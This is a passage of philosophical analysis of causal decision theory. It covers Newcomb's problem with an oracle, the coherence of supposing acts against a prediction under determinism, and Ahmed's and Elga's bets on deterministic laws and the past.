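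If you intervene first, putting the sticker on your own gift leaves an even chance that you have the toy. Conditioning on the oracle's report then rules out the case in which you have the coal, so this choice is worth 1. By the same steps, putting the sticker on your sister's gift is worth 0. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should therefore put the sticker on your own gift.

Stern explains why an interventionist might prefer to intervene before conditioning. If she conditions first, she learns what to expect when events take their default course, but making a choice interferes with that course. In his example, a smoker learns from an oracle that her lungs will blacken, and smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. If the smoker intervenes first and then conditions on black lungs, smoking makes no further difference to her risk of cancer, so she may as well enjoy smoking. Stern finds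 this conclusion clearly right.

Gallow disagrees. If hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs, the smoker knows that her lungs will blacken only because she will smoke. If she found herself refraining, she would have evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she had misremembered the prophecy, so she doesn't know that her lungs will blacken *whatever she does*.

### An oracle at the boxes

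The order can matter a great deal in Newcomb's problem with an oracle. Suppose the predictor is guessing, and the agent assigns a credence of one quarter to each of the four combinations of act and prediction. An oracle she trusts completely then tells her that the prediction will be right, but not what it is. Whether the prediction is right depends partly on her act, so the oracle has told her about an effect of her choice.

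| | One box, full | Both boxes, full | One box, empty | Both boxes, empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |
| Condition, then do(one-box) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Condition, then do(two-box) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | $501,000 |
| Do(one-box), then condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Do(two-box), then condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $1,000 |

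If the agent conditions on the report before intervening on her act, the report removes the cases where act and prediction differ, but the intervention restores them, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If she conditions after intervening, those cases stay excluded, and one-boxing is worth $999,000 more. Hitchcock's rule therefore gives the answer that critics of CDT wanted, without letting the act influence the prediction.

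Hitchcock's rule recommends taking one box only when the agent's certainty comes from evidence about the effects of her choice. In the model where her earlier state fixes both the forecast and the act, she is also certain that the two will match. But she has no information from the future to rule out mismatches after the intervention, so the rule recommends taking both boxes.

Suppose the oracle tells this agent that the prediction will prove right. She was already certain of this, so conditioning on it before the intervention would change nothing. Conditioning on it afterward removes the cases where her act and the prediction differ, and the rule switches to one box. The comparison between her acts apparently shifts by hundreds of thousands of dollars because of information she already had.

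An interventionist could answer that the oracle's report did tell the agent something new, because the model guarantees that the prediction matches the choice only when the choice has its usual causes. An agent who thinks of her choice as an intervention has no such guarantee until she hears the report. This answer is consistent, but it implies that she was not certain beforehand that this prediction was right, and so did not face a perfect prediction. Under Hitchcock's rule, the recommendation therefore depends on whether the stipulated certainty is about how the predictor works or about how this particular game will end, and most statements of Newcomb's problem don't specify which.

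### Gallow's defense of the orthodox order

Gallow thinks causal decision theorists should have no preference in Sticker. Putting the sticker on your own gift gives you good evidence that Santa gave you the toy, but it doesn't change what Santa did. He supports this with the test he used for Lefty and Righty, in which an onlooker can see inside. The same objection applies here, because an onlooker who also trusts the oracle already knows where the sticker will go.

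Gallow also argues that, to work out what would happen if you put the sticker on your sister's gift, we should suppose a choice that doesn't depend on its causal past. The gifts then stay as they are, and the oracle's statement may turn out false. Someone might object that the oracle would still have said what she said, so the toy would have been your sister's, because the oracle spoke before you chose and we normally hold the causes of a choice fixed. But your choice is itself among the causes of the oracle's report, since she saw the future in which you made it, so you can't hold all of that fixed and also suppose that you choose differently.

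Sticker is also evidence against Glymour and Meek's diagnosis. If they were right, causal and evidential decision theorists would stop disagreeing once they accepted that choices are interventions. But suppose both accept that you intervene when you place the sticker. Given the oracle's report, intervening in favor of your own gift is still better news than intervening in favor of your sister's, and it still has no effect on who gets the toy. The two camps therefore still disagree, and Gallow concludes that they disagree about what makes an act worth choosing.

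The orthodox order has its own difficulty when the act's effects are a matter of chance. In another of Gallow's cases, you must flip either a black coin biased two to one toward heads or a white coin with the same bias toward tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. The white coin carries no bet. An oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails. If you condition on this and then use the truncated factorization, the intervention in effect tosses the black coin afresh, with a two-thirds chance of heads. Flipping it is then worth $30, the same as it would be without the prediction.

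Gallow avoids this by requiring strong centering. The black coin is then worth $30 minus $120 times your credence that you will flip it, so CDT recommends it only when that credence is below one quarter. Hitchcock's rule instead values the black coin at −$90 and the white coin at $0, so it always recommends the white. Gallow objects that if you flip the white coin, the oracle's report was about that coin and is no evidence that the black one would have landed tails.

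### Stern's alternative

Stern rejects Hitchcock's order for a different reason, using a case by Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will choose one of the thousand houses in your neighborhood at random tonight and break down its door if he needs to. Your infallible crystal ball shows that your door will be down tomorrow. You could kick it down yourself, but you would hurt your foot. If you don't kick it, the broken door is strong evidence of a burglary. If you do, your kick explains the broken door, and the probability that the burglar chose your house is only one in a thousand. Intervening first and conditioning last therefore recommends kicking down your door, even though your kick doesn't influence the burglar.

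Stern doesn't say whether you should kick, but he thinks causal decision theorists should say no. His remedy is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. You condition on something that brings the door down independently of both you and the burglar, rather than on the fact that the door will be down. Your kick is then no evidence about the burglary. He justifies this with a view of choice that he traces to Frank Ramsey, on which a deliberating agent must treat her choice as irrelevant to anything about which she already has evidence. The drawback is that she deliberates with probabilities that don't match her evidence, since she learned only that the door will be down, not why. Stern recognizes that CDT may have to give up the ordinary Bayesian rule for updating beliefs if it takes this approach.

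Gallow objects that holding such evidence fixed can make good options look no better than bad ones. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold that fixed and suppose you take the $1, you still end up $100 richer, so Stern's rule permits taking the $1.

The rule is also hard to apply to the oracle at the boxes. A door can come down from an independent cause, but whether a prediction is right depends on what the predictor forecast and what the agent does. If the predictor forecast one-boxing and she takes both boxes, an intervention that made the prediction right anyway would be contradictory. She could coherently intervene on the oracle's report instead, so that the oracle announces that the prediction is correct whatever the facts are. But she would learn nothing about the boxes from an announcement the oracle would make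 in any case, and a causal decision theorist who hears it will take both.

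## Whether the supposition is incoherent

One of the LessWrong commenters called it incoherent to imagine choosing anything other than what the laws of physics make happen. As an argument against CDT, the charge has four premises:

1. The prediction is certain to be right.
2. So the contrary act cannot happen.
3. Nobody can coherently suppose something that cannot happen.
4. CDT requires the agent to suppose that the contrary act happens.

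If all four premises are true, CDT requires an incoherent supposition. Each sounds plausible by itself, but "cannot" is ambiguous, and premise 3 is plausible only if the word means the strictest kind of impossibility.

### What contradicts what

An agent's zero credence in a proposition is a fact about her, and it doesn't stop her from supposing that the proposition is true. A driver who is certain that she will not steer into the wall can still suppose that she does.

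Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature, or with the laws together with some fact about the past. This doesn't prevent us from supposing it either. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, expects a general theory of conditionals to cover "If gravity went by the inverse cube of distance", and physicists can calculate what planets would do in that case. Premise 3 is most plausible for contradictions, because nobody can describe a forecast that is both right and wrong about the same act.

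Premise 1 alone supports only zero credence that the agent will choose against the prediction. To reach the stronger conclusion that the agent "cannot" do so, the critic has to add determinism, or an infallible predictor and a fixed past, as Fischer does. Without an assumption of this kind, the step to premise 2 rests on the scope error about "necessarily".

Suppose the predictor in fact forecast that the agent would take one box, and that the past and the deterministic laws together entail that she does. The contrary act is then taking both boxes. Whether a contradiction follows from supposing that she does this depends on what else we suppose.

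| Claims combined | Consistent? | What the combination describes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes both; the forecast was one-boxing | Yes | A wrong forecast |
| She takes both; the forecast is right | Yes | A forecast of two-boxing |
| She takes both; the forecast was one-boxing; the forecast is right | No | Nothing |
| She takes both; the past is the actual past | Yes | A world with other laws |
| She takes both; the actual laws hold | Yes | A world with another past |
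| She takes both; the past is the actual past; the actual laws hold | No | Nothing |

CDT supposes the combination in the first row, which is consistent. If premise 4 means that CDT supposes the third row, it is false, because CDT does not hold the accuracy of the forecast fixed. If premise 4 means that CDT supposes the first row, it is true, but premise 3 then applies only if it covers something weaker than a contradiction. So premises 3 and 4 are not both plausible on either reading.

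The exception is a predictor who is right in every possible world. The first row is then impossible too, though it looks consistent, and the trouble for CDT is real. Timothy Williamson defends the orthodox view that conditionals with impossible antecedents are all true, or at least not false. If they are all true, then in a world where the agent faces a full box and takes only that box, it is true that she would get $1,001,000 if she took both, and also true that she would get $1,000,000, or $1,000, or nothing. Gibbard and Harper's formula would add up all four payoffs at full weight and value two-boxing in that world at $2,002,000. This figure is meaningless, since listing a fifth possible payoff would raise it again. Not everyone accepts the orthodox view. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, finds it odd that if he were a poached egg, he would be a normal human being, as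 the view implies. Rejecting the view would stop the formula from adding up incompatible payoffs, but it would take a further theory to say what two-boxing would pay.

### Keeping the past

The bottom row of the table creates a puzzle that arises even without a predictor. In Dorr's example, determinism is true and you did not blink just now. It seems that if you had blinked, the distant past and the laws of nature would still have been the same. But the past and the laws together entail that you did not blink. If we assume that anything entailed by what would have been true would also have been true, it follows that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked.

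Lewis allows a slight violation of the actual laws. To evaluate what would happen if she took both boxes, he considers a world that matches the actual one perfectly until shortly before the act. Then a "tiny miracle" occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, and she reaches for both boxes. After that, everything follows the actual laws.

Lewis calls an event in another possible world a "miracle" if it violates the laws of the actual world. The word suggests that a law both holds and fails, but the event breaks no law of the world where it happens, because a generalization with an exception in a world isn't a law of that world.

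Lewis reaches this account by asking what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, supposing the button was connected and working. We want the answer to be a nuclear holocaust, so a world with one small miracle in Nixon's brain, followed by the holocaust, has to count as closer to the actual world than any alternative. One alternative has no miracle, but its past differs all the way back. In another, a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire and averts the war, but Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and he is still trembling. In a third, a huge and varied miracle also removes the fingerprints, the memories and the light escaping through the window. Lewis draws a ranking from these comparisons. Avoiding big, widespread miracles matters most, then having as large a region as possible that perfectly matches the actual world, then avoiding small miracles.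 Approximate similarity matters little or not at all.

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, applies this to Newcomb's problem. The forecast was made yesterday, before the miracle, so the opaque box has the same contents in the closest world where she chooses differently. If the box is full, taking both would get her $1,001,000. The supposition that CDT needs therefore describes a definite, consistent course of events, including a wrong forecast and a miracle in a few neurons.

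However, the timing of the prediction matters. Lewis lets the past vary during a short transition period before the act, because otherwise a match that was a foot from the striking surface would have to cross that distance instantly. If the predictor read her brain in the last half second and filled the box at once, the prediction might fall within the transition. Lewis's account would then not guarantee that the box stays full.

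Some people find it hard to believe that an ordinary person could do something that requires a miracle. In a later paper, Lewis accepted that if he had raised his hand, as he was able to do, some law would have been broken. *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, by Uzquiano, describes how Lewis imagined an opponent asking whether he could also bend spoons. Lewis replied that being able to do something that would mean a law had been broken is different from being able to break a law. He denies the principle, as Pruss (2010) formulates it in *Lewis on what we can do*, that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The miracle would come before he raised his hand, so raising it would not have caused the miracle.

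The distinction answers the worry about the laws, but causal decision theorists shouldn't use it for the forecast. They have to accept that the agent could take both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing, and that her own act would then make the forecast wrong. This ability is much less remarkable than bending a spoon with one's mind, since anyone can make a guess about herself wrong by doing something else.

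### Keeping the laws

Dorr would rather give up the exact past than the laws. On his view, if you had blinked, the laws would still have held without exception, and the whole history of the world would have been different, though only microscopically until shortly before the blink. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, lists Barry Loewer among several philosophers with similar positions. One method he associates with Loewer and others is to make a local change to the present, change the rest of the present as little as possible, and run the laws forward and backward from there, while keeping the universe's orderly, low-entropy beginning.

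Lewis had rejected worlds of this kind because small differences quickly grow into big ones, so a lawful world where Nixon presses the button might have a wildly different history. Dorr uses the same fact to support his own view. In the deterministic theories that physicists take seriously, a world that starts close enough to ours will stay as close as we like for as long as we like. Because small differences grow so fast, worlds that stay close until a given moment can diverge widely right after it. Whenever someone spins a roulette wheel, he thinks, for each number there is some lawful world that matches ours almost exactly until the spin and in which the ball lands on that number. The same goes for the neurons that determine whether a person blinks.

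One might object that if the past would have been different, the blink must have caused the difference. Dorr answers that Lewis's transition period already makes the recent past depend on the present. Without that dependence, one would have to say that if Dorr had begun driving to Princeton at noon, he would have been in his kitchen until noon and then in his car, without having walked to it. He sees no reason to count long-range dependence involving microscopic details as backward causation if short-range dependence on the future doesn't count.

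In his main argument against miracles, a philosopher of physics named Frank has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic, and is debating Nancy, who thinks the law has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water, an exception would have occurred, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. That sounds absurd, and it would also let Frank console himself after doing anything foolish, since he could always reflect that otherwise his life's work would have been wrong.

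Dorr considers whether a defender of Lewis could produce an equally absurd case against his own account. He imagines Lavinia, who has devoted her career to a claim about the early universe which, given the laws, entails that there is no glass of water on her lectern. On Dorr's account, if there had been a glass of water there, her career would have been a mistake. But physical facts of that sort are far too complicated for anyone to write down, so Lavinia can only pick out her claim by mentioning the lectern, and it is hardly absurd that her success then depends on what is on it. Her case is therefore less absurd than Frank's, which is a decent reason to prefer Dorr's account, although McNamara thinks that cases like Frank's show only that context affects what we hold fixed.

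Keeping the laws does not generally keep the forecast accurate, though someone who objects to two-boxing might hope it would. On Dorr's account, the closest worlds match ours in nearly everything large enough to notice, and a note reading "one box" and a million dollars in cash are both that large. Dorr finds it natural to state the dominance argument for two-boxing in terms of what the agent would get.

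Even if the predictor had measured every particle in her body, a microscopic change in the past might not have shown up in the forecast, because the predictor's instruments might have misread her. Dorr's treatment of a comet suggests how. We ordinarily think that if a comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have killed the politicians there, although in a lawful world astronomers would have had weeks to see it coming. Dorr points out that we can still keep the history of the Earth approximately as it was, because in some lawful worlds unlikely arrangements of air molecules deflect the comet's light whenever an astronomer looks.

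If the laws guarantee that the forecast matches the act, no world that obeys them contains a wrong forecast. Supposing a different act while keeping the laws then means supposing a different forecast too, so a version of CDT built on Dorr's account of conditionals would seem to recommend taking one box. A version built on Lewis's account would still recommend taking both, because a small miracle after the forecast would leave the box full. The choice between these accounts therefore decides what CDT recommends in this version of Newcomb's problem, but this version requires much more than the agent's certainty that the forecast is right.

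### Gallow's attempt to keep both

Gallow thinks both losses are unnecessary. He wants it to be true that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and also true that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. On his interventionist account, a conditional about what an act would bring about is true if some correct causal model makes it true under an intervention on the act.

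A model is correct only if it meets three conditions. The variables must be distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values be possible. The equations must still hold in nearby worlds where the variables on the right-hand side take other values. And those variables must not influence one another in ways that the model leaves out.

To find out whether a different choice would have meant a miracle, Gallow uses a model with variables for the choice and for whether there is a miracle, but not for the initial conditions. A person might choose either way with or without a miracle, so all combinations of the two are possible. It is harder to show that the choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle.

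Gallow argues that your choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, even if Lewis is right that the nearby worlds where you choose differently contain miracles. Those worlds make it look as if choosing differently brings a miracle about, but we also have to examine nearby worlds where you make the same choice. The actual world is one of these, and it has no miracle. In others you make the same choice in a slightly different way, and by Lewis's standards those worlds do contain miracles. Whether there is a miracle is therefore not a function of what you choose. So when we set the choice to the other option, we hold fixed that there is no miracle.

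He makes the same argument about the initial conditions, using a second model that contains the choice and the initial conditions but not the miracle. If nearby worlds always share the actual initial conditions, no choice makes a difference to them. If the initial conditions vary across nearby worlds, as they do on Dorr's view, then the choice you actually made occurs with the actual conditions in one world and with slightly different ones in others, so again they are not a function of the choice.

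Gallow's theory avoids a contradiction because it implies that the laws would have held and that the beginning would have been the same, but leaves open whether both would have been true together. A model that combined all three variables would have to allow for a different choice, the same beginning and no miracle, and no possible world is like that. The three variables are therefore not distinct, and no correct model contains them all. Gallow gives up the rule that Dorr relied on, that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.

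He has an independent reason for requiring distinct variables. Without the requirement, a model could include both whether a die lands high and whether it lands odd. It might then imply that a die that landed on five would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, which seems false.

This approach, with variables for the act, the forecast and the payoff, gives the usual result for Newcomb's boxes, that a full box would still be full if she took both. But it requires that a mismatch between the act and the forecast be possible. If the predictor is right in every possible world, the act and the forecast are not distinct, and Gallow's theory would not determine what she would get by taking the other option.

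### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* raises eleven objections, and one of the first concerns the nearby worlds. Gallow describes these as not too different from the actual world by intuitive standards of similarity, but Schwarz objects that the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any world with a miracle is. Gallow includes other worlds because he doesn't want to conclude that the birth of Jesus, by itself, determined the Defenestration of Prague sixteen centuries later. Had Jesus been born in a slightly different way, history might have gone differently. Schwarz grants that we might want an equation to hold however an event comes about, but he asks about an event described so precisely that it could happen in only one way. Gallow answers in the comments that other things around it could still vary,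 and Schwarz replies that he would like some independent motivation for letting them vary.

Another objection concerns abrupt changes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, a dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and nobody would have held an inquiry into the disappearing cars. But if we intervene to remove the cars at that moment and keep the fact that they entered the road a minute earlier, we should expect the inquiry. Gallow responds that variables carry presuppositions about the rest of the system. Schwarz doesn't see how this helps. I don't have to settle the dispute for Newcomb's problem, because nobody there investigates why a woman picked up a second box.

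The objection that bears most directly on coherence is that Gallow's two models do not fit together. Schwarz would have thought that two correct partial models of the world's causal structure must fit into a larger correct one. Gallow accepts that his do not, and says that combining them would take more elaborate tools than anyone now has, which would be worth developing. Schwarz replies that combining the models would undo the proposal. If a larger model contained the choice, the miracle and the beginning, setting the choice to the other option would have to produce a miracle, a different beginning or an impossible combination, the three results Gallow set out to avoid.

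Schwarz also constructs a case in which the past seems to depend on the present. Suppose the laws have a parameter that is either 0 or 1, and the model includes only the fact that one of the two versions holds without exception. This weaker fact, the actual beginning and a different choice are consistent, so one model can include all three. But if the beginning and the weaker fact are held fixed while the choice changes, the parameter must have its other value, and history must have taken a different course. Someone who bets that a certain past event never happened could then win. Gallow at first misread the example. He then traced the trouble to a simplification of an earlier version of his theory, which required an equation to still hold under further suppositions made from within the nearby worlds. Schwarz finds this requirement strange, since a world with a miracle may well have a different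 causal structure from ours.

Gallow's theory may still give CDT what it needs in Newcomb's problem, since the payoffs depend on the forecast and the act, not on the laws and the beginning of the universe jointly. But it is a less satisfying answer to the charge of incoherence than Lewis's or Dorr's, because they each describe a whole world in which the agent takes the other option, while Gallow avoids the contradiction by not describing one.

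### A charge against every unchosen act

If determinism is true, the past and the laws rule out every act that people don't perform, whether or not somebody predicted it. Given the entire past and the laws, a man who left his umbrella at home could not have taken it. If that made it incoherent to suppose that he took it, he could not sensibly think that he would have stayed dry with it. The objection would therefore apply to nearly all thought about alternatives in a deterministic world, not just to CDT's supposition that the agent acts against the prediction.

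Some incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out free choice, might accept this for deliberation. Gallow answers that we would still need such suppositions to explain why things happen. Dorr gives the example of dominoes. Given a description of a deterministic arrangement, we can work out which dominoes would make a bell ring if they fell, and it is hard to believe that this skill leads us into error whenever the dominoes obey deterministic laws.

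This reply defeats the version of the charge that appeals to physics, but it doesn't show that CDT uses the right supposition. The critic can agree that the man may suppose he took his umbrella, and propose that he do so by supposing a lawful world with a different past, in which he remembered the rain. Likewise, the agent facing the boxes can suppose a lawful world in which she takes both boxes and the predictor, who examined a slightly different person, forecast that she would. This supposition is also consistent. Under it the forecast changes with her act, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

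The options now look like this, for an agent who in fact takes one box and finds the million.

| How we suppose that she takes both | The past | The laws | The forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small miracle | The same until shortly before the act | Slightly violated | Still one-boxing |
| Microscopic change | Nearly the same throughout | Kept | Still one-boxing, if the laws allow an error |
| Gallow's intervention | The same beginning | Kept, but no verdict on both together | Still one-boxing |
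| The critic's lawful world | Different enough to change the forecast | Kept | Two-boxing |

A causal decision theorist will object that the last row varies something the act does not cause. Gallow illustrates the danger with an example from Frank Jackson. You are standing on a high roof with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net, and you would live. Both remarks can be true, because we hold different things fixed. But only mine is useful to someone deciding whether to jump, because your lack of a death wish will not put a net there.

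The critic might say that the roof is a bad comparison because you can see that there is no net, whereas the agent can't see into the box. Nozick's example of the man who doesn't know which of two men was his father avoids this objection. Suppose that the fatal gene is perfectly correlated with choosing the scholarly life. In a lawful world where the man chose baseball instead, he would not have the gene. By the critic's reasoning, he should play baseball so that he can suppose himself healthy, but Nozick called such reasoning wild. A critic who wants to one-box but rejects this conclusion about the gene has to find a relevant difference between a gene and a forecast. Perhaps it matters that the predictor worked out the agent's reasoning, while the gene merely influenced the man's. That might be a good reason to let the forecast vary with the act, but it concerns what the agent's choice controls,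 so the critic would have to defend it without relying on the charge of incoherence.

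## Bets on the laws and on the past

A causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's boxes holds the forecast fixed but not its accuracy, because only the accuracy depends on her act. Arif Ahmed devised two bets in which this explanation fails. In place of a forecast, they involve a deterministic theory that may be true. If it is, the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together entail what the agent does. The past state corresponds to the forecast and the laws to the guarantee that the forecast is right, but she has no influence over either.

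Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to logic, because the facts outside an agent's causal control are not closed under logical consequence. She has no causal control over the past or the laws, but together they entail her act, which she does control. CDT therefore cannot compare two acts while holding fixed everything she does not cause. It has to let either the laws or the past vary, and someone can then offer her a bet on whichever one varies.

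### A bet on a deterministic theory

In Ahmed's (2013) *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, the agent bets on a theory, D, the claim that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature. Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson who defends the orthodox view of impossible antecedents) and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe the agent as a scientist who has filled a paper with evidence for D and has only to affirm or deny D in the conclusion. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. If her credence in D is 0.9, it seems obvious that she should affirm it.

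To find out what CDT recommends, we can combine Gibbard and Harper's formula with Lewis's small miracles. Let a be her credence that she will affirm D. Suppose that her answer is independent of whether D is true, and that if D is false, it would have been false whichever answer she gave.

| What is actually so | Her credence | If she affirmed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| She affirms, and D is true | 0.9a | Right | Right |
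| She denies, and D is true | 0.9(1 − a) | Wrong | Wrong |
| She affirms, and D is false | 0.1a | Wrong | Right |
| She denies, and D is false | 0.1(1 − a) | Wrong | Right |

In the top row, the past and D together entail that she affirms D. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same until a small miracle shortly before she wrote, so D would have been false and her denial right. In the second row, the past and D entail that she denies D. If she had affirmed it, a miracle would have occurred, so D would have been false and her affirmation wrong.

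Adding up the cases in which each answer would be right gives

U(affirm) = 0.9a

U(deny) = 0.9a + 0.1a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.9a + 0.1.

Denying D leads by 0.1, her credence that D is false, whichever answer she expects to write. If she thinks she is equally likely to write either, affirming scores 0.45 and denying 0.55. Most of that 0.55 comes from the case in which D is true and she affirms it, but it would have been false if she had denied it. More evidence for D narrows the gap, but the two answers tie only if she is certain of D. At a credence of 0.999, denying still leads by 0.001. With these conditionals, CDT tells a scientist to deny a theory she believes. Ahmed argues that the objection applies to every existing version of CDT, and that the only modification that escapes it entails incompatibilism.

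### A bet on the past

*Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (Ahmed 2014) presents the bet on the past. H is a proposition about the exact state of the world at some time in the distant past, and the agent must choose between two bets on H, here called Low and High. The stakes below are McNamara's.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| **High** | wins $10 | loses $1 |

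She knows that H and D together entail that she takes Low, and that not-H and D together entail that she takes High. If she is certain of D, she can therefore infer from taking Low that she wins a dollar, and from taking High that she loses one. But she has no influence over H, and High pays $9 more than Low whether or not H is true, so CDT recommends High. Ahmed takes this to refute CDT, and in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* he uses the bet to support one-boxing.

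A committed two-boxer could accept the verdict, because she already thinks an agent should sometimes choose the act that is worse news, and the reasoning here has the same form. Adam Elga makes the resemblance to Newcomb's problem exact. In his version, Newcomb on the Past, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises her hand now. She greatly prefers H to be true, which is worth M to her, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down, which is worth T.

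| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **She raises her hand** | M | 0 |
| **She keeps it down** | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes, and it gains her T whatever the world was like in 1900.

### Elga's proof

Ahmed's arguments ruled out versions of CDT one at a time, which left room for hope that some version nobody had thought of would get both bets right. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, removes most of that hope. He considers every theory that values an act by supposing it and then averaging over the worlds that remain:

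U(A) = Σ_w P_A(w) × V(w)

P_A(w) is the agent's credence in world w on the supposition that she does A. Elga requires only that these credences obey the laws of probability and give A probability 1. EDT, which supposes A by conditioning on it, fits this description. So do Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's, provided they use the same rule for supposing in every decision.

Elga shows that no theory of this kind can recommend that an agent raise her hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the Past. The proof uses the same agent, with the same credences, in both problems, and her credence in D is above one half. In the bet on the laws, she affirms D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. Her credences under the two suppositions are as follows.

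| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supposing her hand is up** | p | q | 0 | r |
| **Supposing it is down** | 0 | x | y | z |

The two zeros mark the impossible combinations. If D is true and her hand is up, then the state of the world in 1900 together with D entailed that she would raise it, so H is also true. No possible world, then, has her hand up with D true and H false. H and D together entail that her hand is up, so no possible world combines them with her hand down.

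1. In the bet on the laws, raising her hand wins if D is true, so it is worth p. Keeping it down wins if D is false, so it is worth x + z. Raising it has to come out better, so x + z < p.
2. In Newcomb on the Past, raising her hand is worth M(p + q). Keeping it down is worth Mx + T, since she gets T for certain. Keeping it down has to come out better, so M(p + q) < Mx + T.
3. Dividing by M and rearranging gives p + q − x < T/M. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so p + q − x cannot be positive. Therefore p ≤ x − q.
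4. Lines 1 and 3 together give x + z < x − q, and so z + q < 0. But z and q are probabilities, and neither can be negative.

The conflict can also be explained without algebra. If her hand is up, D can be true only if H is, so D is no more probable than H. Two-boxing about the past requires H to be at least as probable with her hand down as with it up. If her hand is down, H can be true only if D is false, so the falsity of D is at least as probable as H. Denying D is therefore at least as likely to win as affirming it. The first and third steps each depend on a different empty cell.

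If those cells could hold credence, both verdicts would be available. Suppose her credence in D is 0.9, her credence in H is 0.5, and the four columns get 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05 whichever act is supposed. Then affirming D wins with probability 0.9, and keeping her hand down gains T without making H less likely. CDT treats Newcomb's problem the same way, putting credence on cases that the agent has ruled out. A wrong forecast is at least possible there, but here the calculation gives 0.45 to a contradiction, a raised hand in a world whose past and laws entail a lowered one.

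### Giving up one of the verdicts

Elga, who describes himself as a causal decision theorist, lists several ways out without choosing one. A causal decision theorist could give up the verdict about the laws. Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that if determinism is true, our choices do influence what the laws are. The idea is less strange if laws are only summaries of what happens, since what people do is part of what happens. But the scientist's evidence for D would then be irrelevant. She should deny D because her denial would help make it false, and it is hard to believe that she has so much influence over mechanics.

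Another option is to give up two-boxing about the past, as a version of CDT built on Dorr's conditionals does. It keeps the laws and lets the microscopic past vary. On this version, if the agent had taken High, H would have been false and she would have lost a dollar. Elga suggests that a defender might accept losing the two-boxing verdict here because the agent has such eccentric values, caring about the exact state of every particle in 1900.

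Williamson and Sandgren reply with a third bet, Betting on History. A researcher is convinced of determinism and has overwhelming evidence that the universe was once in a certain precise state. She must affirm or deny that it was. On Dorr's account, if she affirms it and is right, then had she denied it, the past would have been different and she would have been right too. So CDT permits her to deny something she firmly believes, just as it did with D. The researcher would lose money by acting on Dorr's conditionals, though he can fairly say that it sounds harmless to let a few atoms in the distant past depend on what we do now.

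One could also give up the assumption that a single rule for supposing acts works for every decision. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory scores an act in each state by comparing it with a benchmark for that state, without using supposition. It gives both verdicts Elga wants, though Elga notes that it has counterexamples of its own.

### Whether the bet on the past is a Newcomb problem

In his 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce denied that Betting on the Past is a genuine Newcomb problem. If it isn't, the dominance argument does not apply to it. As Elga explains the reasoning, a dependency hypothesis should remain true whatever the agent does. The four combinations of H and D, which are the obvious candidates here, fail this test. For instance, if H and D are both true, they would not both have been true if the agent had acted otherwise.

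This gives a causal decision theorist a principled way to distinguish the bet from Newcomb's problem. McNamara attributes to Joyce the view that in any genuine Newcomb problem, the agent believes she has the power to make the prediction wrong, even if she is certain that she won't. She can believe she has the power to prove a forecaster wrong, but not the power to do something that the actual past and the true laws together rule out.

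Elga objects that Joyce considers only one way of dividing up the possibilities, but he also proves something that helps Joyce. Assume that an agent's credences in H and D must both stay the same when she supposes an act, as seems right if she influences neither. In the proof's notation, p and y must then both equal her credence in D, and x must equal p + q. Since x + y + z = 1, we get 2p + q + z = 1, so p is at most one half. If she finds D more likely than not, she therefore cannot treat both H and D as independent of her act, and no set of dependency hypotheses can meet CDT's usual requirements.

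Joyce's position has unattractive implications for the scientist. As Fusco describes the position, if D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is contrary to the laws, though she does not know which, so she is not really facing a decision. She may therefore ignore the columns in which D is true, even if she finds D very probable. If this advice covers the bet on the laws, only the columns in which D is false remain, so the scientist should deny D. If the advice is instead that she faces no decision, CDT gives her no guidance on how to finish her paper. Both results are unattractive because her evidence seems to make the answer plain.

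### Credences that shift with the decision

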